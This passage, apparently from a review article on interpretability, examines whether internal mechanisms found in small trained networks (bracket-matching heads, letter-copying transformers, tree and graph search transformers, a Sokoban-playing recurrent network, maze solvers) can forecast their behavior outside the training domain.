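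The definition of a sign-matching head suggests a reason. Every out-of-domain test string ends at depth zero, so the head attends more to positions without violations and less to the evidence the network needs to reject the string. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from earlier in training, because the heads are more common in networks trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts.

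This reversal appears when the heads are classified by their behavior on out-of-domain strings, which a forecaster would not have. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, ablating either type tended to lower the nesting score. The heads used for the forecast therefore mostly seem to support the rule they predict. The two classifications can differ because a head's preference on familiar strings does not always carry over to out-of-domain strings.

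Li and colleagues suggest that the effects of ablation inside and outside the training domain are only weakly correlated (0.24) because backup mechanisms compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern inside a network can help predict the network's behavior without causing it. They compare their method to twin studies, which use correlations in identical and fraternal twins to study heredity. Editing a single gene is a more direct test, but it can be less informative because it can disrupt unrelated processes. They call their aim instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe reality.

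Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a contrasting position in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They distinguish three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

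Li and colleagues avoid that mistake by presenting their result as a correlation. The more relevant objection is that a correlation may not hold in new conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one set of inputs supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on those inputs but fail on others. For example, hyperparameters in the bracket study were the best predictor among similar networks, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on new combinations. The heads also became less accurate predictors, but their accuracy fell much less.

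Causal evidence has a similar weakness, since an ablation shows only what happens on the inputs tested. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to state the conditions under which a finding should transfer. For small networks and exact tasks, a complete mechanistic account can sometimes supply those conditions, as the proofs about counters do.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* supports the causal side with experiments. It compares ways to predict whether a language model's answers are correct on five tasks, after changes such as typing errors or a different language. A method based on causally important parts of the model did best in eight of ten cases. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay within a given range. On this task, where guessing scores 0.5, a predictor trained on the model's activations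 at the end of the question scored 0.955 on familiar questions but 0.627 when the currency sign changed. The causal method's score fell from 0.907 to 0.856.

This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because the two studies predict different things. The causal method involves running the model on each new input to predict whether its answer is right, while the attention patterns are used to predict a network's general rule before it is run on any new input. Nobody has compared causal and correlational predictors on the bracket networks in a way that would settle which is better at predicting the general rule in advance.

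Two studies from September 2026 examine overlap between circuits. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds that language models generalize better between two ways of writing a problem when they use similar circuits for both. But the model's uncertainty about its answer, which can be measured without looking inside the model, predicts correctness at least as well. For image classifiers, *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between a circuit-based score and accuracy on new kinds of image.

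### Two networks that copy letters

The attention-based forecasts require a population of trained networks whose behavior is already known. A researcher who works out a network's procedure can forecast that network's behavior without such a population. An amateur researcher did this in a post on an AI alignment forum, using small transformers of 5,000 to 10,000 weights that learned to continue repeating sequences.

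Each training sequence is a block of six letters written four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF, so every letter after the first block is predictable. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct next letter, so lower is better. Two of the networks had similar test losses. A one-layer network, modified so that a head can match a position by the letter before it, had a loss of 1.24, and a network with two ordinary layers had a loss of 1.40.

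The researcher first found a weakness within the training domain. A transformer has a direct path from the current letter to the scores for the next one that bypasses attention. This path is a matrix, and the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values indicates whether letters tend to raise their own scores (near 1) or lower them (near −1). The value was close to −1 in both networks. Lowering the current letter's score helps on most sequences, since a random letter matches the one before it only once in 26 times. But it should make predictions worse on blocks such as AABBCC, and the loss on sequences with repeated letters was indeed 2.31 for both networks.

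The more important forecast concerned sequences that begin with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, which never occur in training. From the attention patterns and the weights, the researcher reconstructed these procedures:

1. In the one-layer network, two heads copy the letter five places before the current one. The other two suppress the last few letters, so that the network does not repeat them.
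2. In the two-layer network, the second layer copies the first occurrence of the letter that should come next. Other parts suppress the last four to six letters.

After XYZRSTABCDEF, the first procedure continues with the recent block, ABCDEF, and the second goes back to XYZRST. The researcher stated this expectation and then measured each network's loss on both continuations, over the last 12 letters of many such sequences:

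| Continuation | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| The recent block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| The first block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Both networks preferred the continuation that the researcher had predicted. This prediction was better than a general warning that the networks would do badly, because it specified a different output for each network. The result is especially clear for the two-layer network, where a loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% for each letter, and a loss of 6.42 to less than 0.2%.

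The one-layer network's preference was much weaker, with typical probabilities of 48% and 37%. The account of its mechanism is also incomplete. Besides copying the letter five places back, the network must be using the identity of the letters to find its place. Copying alone would give almost no probability to XYZRST when that block first returned, but an average loss of 0.99 over the 12 letters means that the network's typical probability for those six letters was at least 14%, well above the 4% from guessing.

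The researcher tested only one network of each design and expressed less confidence in the two-layer account. The networks would probably have behaved somewhat differently anyway because their designs differed, but knowing only that would not have been enough to predict which one would return to the first block.

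## Search networks on larger mazes and graphs

In a search task, a network must find a route through a maze, a puzzle or a graph (a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges). If a transformer builds its route piece by piece and each layer adds one step, the number of layers sets the maximum number of steps it can join before it answers. A network that repeats the same local update can in principle keep searching for as long as it runs.

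The limit also depends on how the transformer joins the pieces of a path. On a graph with nine vertices in a row, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I, the stepwise and merging methods get farther from A at different rates. In the stepwise method, the first layer only gathers the edges, and each later layer follows one of them. In the merging method, each vertex stores its neighbor in the first layer. In each later layer, it looks up the farthest vertex it has stored and copies what that vertex has stored.

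| After layer | One step per layer | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | E |
| 4 | D | I |

In layer 3, for example, A has stored C and C has stored E, so A can now reach E. Merging doubles the reach with every layer, so after six layers it covers 32 edges, while the stepwise method covers five.

### Climbing a tree one edge per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. They trained it on 150,000 random trees of 16 vertices, in which each vertex has at most two children. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. Going down from the root involves choices, but every vertex has only one parent, so the network works upward from the goal:

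1. The first layer copies each edge's parent to the position of its child. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network predicts the next vertex.
2. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the vertex reached so far and fetches its parent.

Five layers remain after the first, so this procedure can climb five edges. To test it, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at that height above the goal. If the head passes on only the identity of that vertex, the swap should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

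The network still worked on paths longer than five edges. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees, some of which had much longer paths (the paper illustrates ones of 8, 10 and 13 edges). It has two other mechanisms for these. First, it uses positions that hold no useful information, such as commas, as working memory, where it climbs from other vertices at the same time. The last layers then join these pieces to the main path. Second, it raises the scores of those children of the current vertex that have children of their own. This is only a guess, but it works well on long paths, which tend to have fewer branches.

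Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the working-memory positions with those from other trees. This had no effect for goals up to four edges away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. The five-edge limit therefore marks the point where the network starts to rely on its other mechanisms, and it would have been wrong to predict failure from it.

The fuller account could support a better forecast, which is that the network is most likely to fail when no stored piece bridges the gap and both children have children of their own. A researcher could list such trees in advance, because the working-memory positions tend to start from particular vertices, but Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this forecast. They could not test larger trees because the network has symbols for only 16 vertices. Like the network for addition modulo 113, it cannot take inputs larger than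 those in its domain.

### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer transformers on graphs of up to 41 vertices with one-way edges and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the network must output the next vertex on a path between them. They measure an example's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The largest possible lookahead is 20, since two branches of 20 steps and the start use all 41 vertices.

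To find the mechanism, the researchers changed individual attention weights and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important weight depended on. In almost all the examples they analyzed, a chain of merges connected the vertices on the path to the final answer. They did not find this procedure when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network.

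Merging implies a limit of 32 steps for six layers, or 16 if the last layer is needed to pick the answer. One network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also succeeded at 13 and 14 but not at anything larger, so it fell short of both limits. The number of layers can't be the reason, because a network of the same design handled lookaheads of up to 20 nearly perfectly after training on them.

Saparov and colleagues attribute the early failure to the merges, many of which did not join the largest sets available. For example, a vertex that has stored four steps might join them to a piece of one step instead of four, and so reach five steps instead of eight. The network had more layers than its training examples required, so training did not push it towards larger merges.

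This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Saparov and colleagues do not use the merges they observed to calculate how far this particular network should reach. That calculation would give a real forecast, whereas the doubling rule gives only an upper limit.

Difficulty in learning the task often limited the networks more than their depth did. With eight layers, the share of training runs that learned the task fell close to zero as the graphs grew. With graph size fixed at 31 vertices, larger networks did not learn the task more reliably.

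A network can also get around the limit on layers by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) applies this idea to the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues. A one-layer transformer writes the path from the goal to the root, then reverses it. Saparov and colleagues found that three layers were enough when the network wrote out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. But these networks, too, had more trouble learning on larger graphs.

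*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) combines the two approaches in theory. Its network also searches depth-first, but at each step its layers identify which neighbors of the current vertex lie within a certain distance of the goal. On this account, a goal beyond that distance need not cause a wrong answer, because the network can continue by trial and error.

### A plan that fades with distance

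In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels, each with 10 × 10 squares and four boxes. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its state to the next move. It updates every square with the same small grids of weights, called kernels, so each update depends mainly on nearby squares.

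A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described how the network stores and builds its plan. Its state includes 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the level. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, a high value on a square means that the player will push a box right from there. The network builds a route as follows:

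1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets by starting short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked piece and erase it.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold planned moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box movements changed the player's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases.

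The kernels work on a grid of any size, but the part of the network that chooses a move accepts only 10 × 10 levels. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced that part with a simple readout of the planned next move, which matched the original's choice 77.9% of the time. The modified network solved 64 of the 484 levels (13%) that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions, and 221 of the 486 (45%) that were no larger. Size may not fully explain this gap, because the levels came from puzzle collections of very uneven difficulty and some had more than four boxes.

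Levels with a single zigzag corridor give a cleaner test. The network solved them up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and larger, no matter how much extra time it had before moving. Someone who knew only that each update extends the plan by a square would wrongly expect extra time to help.

The 2025 study found that the values in the plan channels shrink as the plan gets longer. On a 40 × 40 level, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each new square receives 80% of the previous square's value. After 10 squares, only about a tenth is left, and waiting longer does not bring it back. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, and the value then takes about 56 squares to fall to a tenth. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the value grows at every square. (The real update is not this simple, and its values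 can't grow without limit.)

The network responded in a similar way. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the state by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of another level that it had previously failed to solve at 30 × 30. On much larger levels the plan faded again, and stronger scaling could make the values chaotic. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

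Fading was proposed as an explanation after the 2024 paper had already reported the failure at 16 × 16. The scaling experiment makes it much more convincing, because changing the suspected cause moved the failure to larger levels. The result does not fit perfectly, though, because scaling only the kernels of the plan channels, which are the ones that matter according to this explanation, worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the state. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar extension kernels in four other trained networks, but did not use the rate of fading to predict the level size at which any of them would fail.

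They came closer to forecasting which route the network takes when there is more than one. Their account implies that it takes the route that connects first, which is usually but not always the shortest. They built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and set the network's starting state so that both were nearly complete. The network took the longer route when each had two squares left, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two.

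The second result follows from the account. In the first case the routes were the same length, so the account implied only that length should not decide between them, and the researchers explained the winner afterward by the strength of its signal. The test also used one specially built level and a state set by hand. The account is incomplete on ordinary levels too, where moving the player one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

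### Maze solvers that run for longer

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained networks to mark the route through a maze by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. The networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 repetitions. Earlier networks of this kind had solved mazes no larger than 13 × 13, and their answers got worse when they ran for too long.

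Bansal and colleagues changed the network to receive the maze again at every repetition, so that it could not lose that information. They also changed the training so that the network continued from partly finished solutions, which discouraged it from learning behavior that depended on the number of repetitions. With more repetitions, the new networks solved 59 × 59 mazes and often succeeded on 201 × 201 ones. This shows that a repeated update can work far outside its training domain, but Bansal and colleagues did not predict this result from a mechanism.

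In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) investigated what procedure one of these networks follows. An earlier study had suggested dead-end filling, which repeatedly closes any open square with only one open neighbor, except the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this closes every side passage from its end and leaves only the route. A loop has no dead end to fill from, so it stays in the answer.

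The table compares this procedure with the network on three kinds of maze. The training mazes had no loops, and their start always had a single exit.

| Mazes | Dead-end filling | Network |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, one exit from the start | Correct | Correct on all test mazes, up to 99 × 99 |
| With loops | Leaves loops in the answer | Also leaves loops in the answer |
| No loops, start may have several exits | Correct | 72% correct at 9 × 9 |

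The network and dead-end filling gave the same answer on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. Their agreement on mazes with loops is good evidence that the network uses this procedure, because dead-end filling predicts a specific wrong answer there and the network produces it. More repetitions didn't help on mazes with loops, which is also consistent with dead-end filling, since the procedure never fills a loop however long it runs.

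The last row is evidence against the account. Dead-end filling solves every maze in that row, so its fidelity there equals the network's accuracy of 72%. Accuracy fell further as the number of exits increased, but Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors. Perhaps the network learned to rely on the start having a single exit, as it did in every training maze. The overall agreement is evidently high because of which mazes were included in the test.

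The comparison with dead-end filling is close to a forecast because the idea existed before Knutson and colleagues tested it on loops. But they do not report predicting the result before running the network, and their evidence comes from its answers, not its weights. Retraining networks with even a small share of looped mazes dramatically improved performance on loops, but they could not identify the procedure the retrained networks used.

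They also tested the common explanation that such networks can run for so long because the state settles at a fixed point once the maze is solved. In the network that solved every maze up to 99 × 99, the state sometimes kept switching between two points or two loops while the answer stayed correct. A different design reliably settled at a fixed point, but its accuracy declined on mazes larger than 59 × 59. Whether the state settles is therefore a poor predictor of how large a maze a network can solve.
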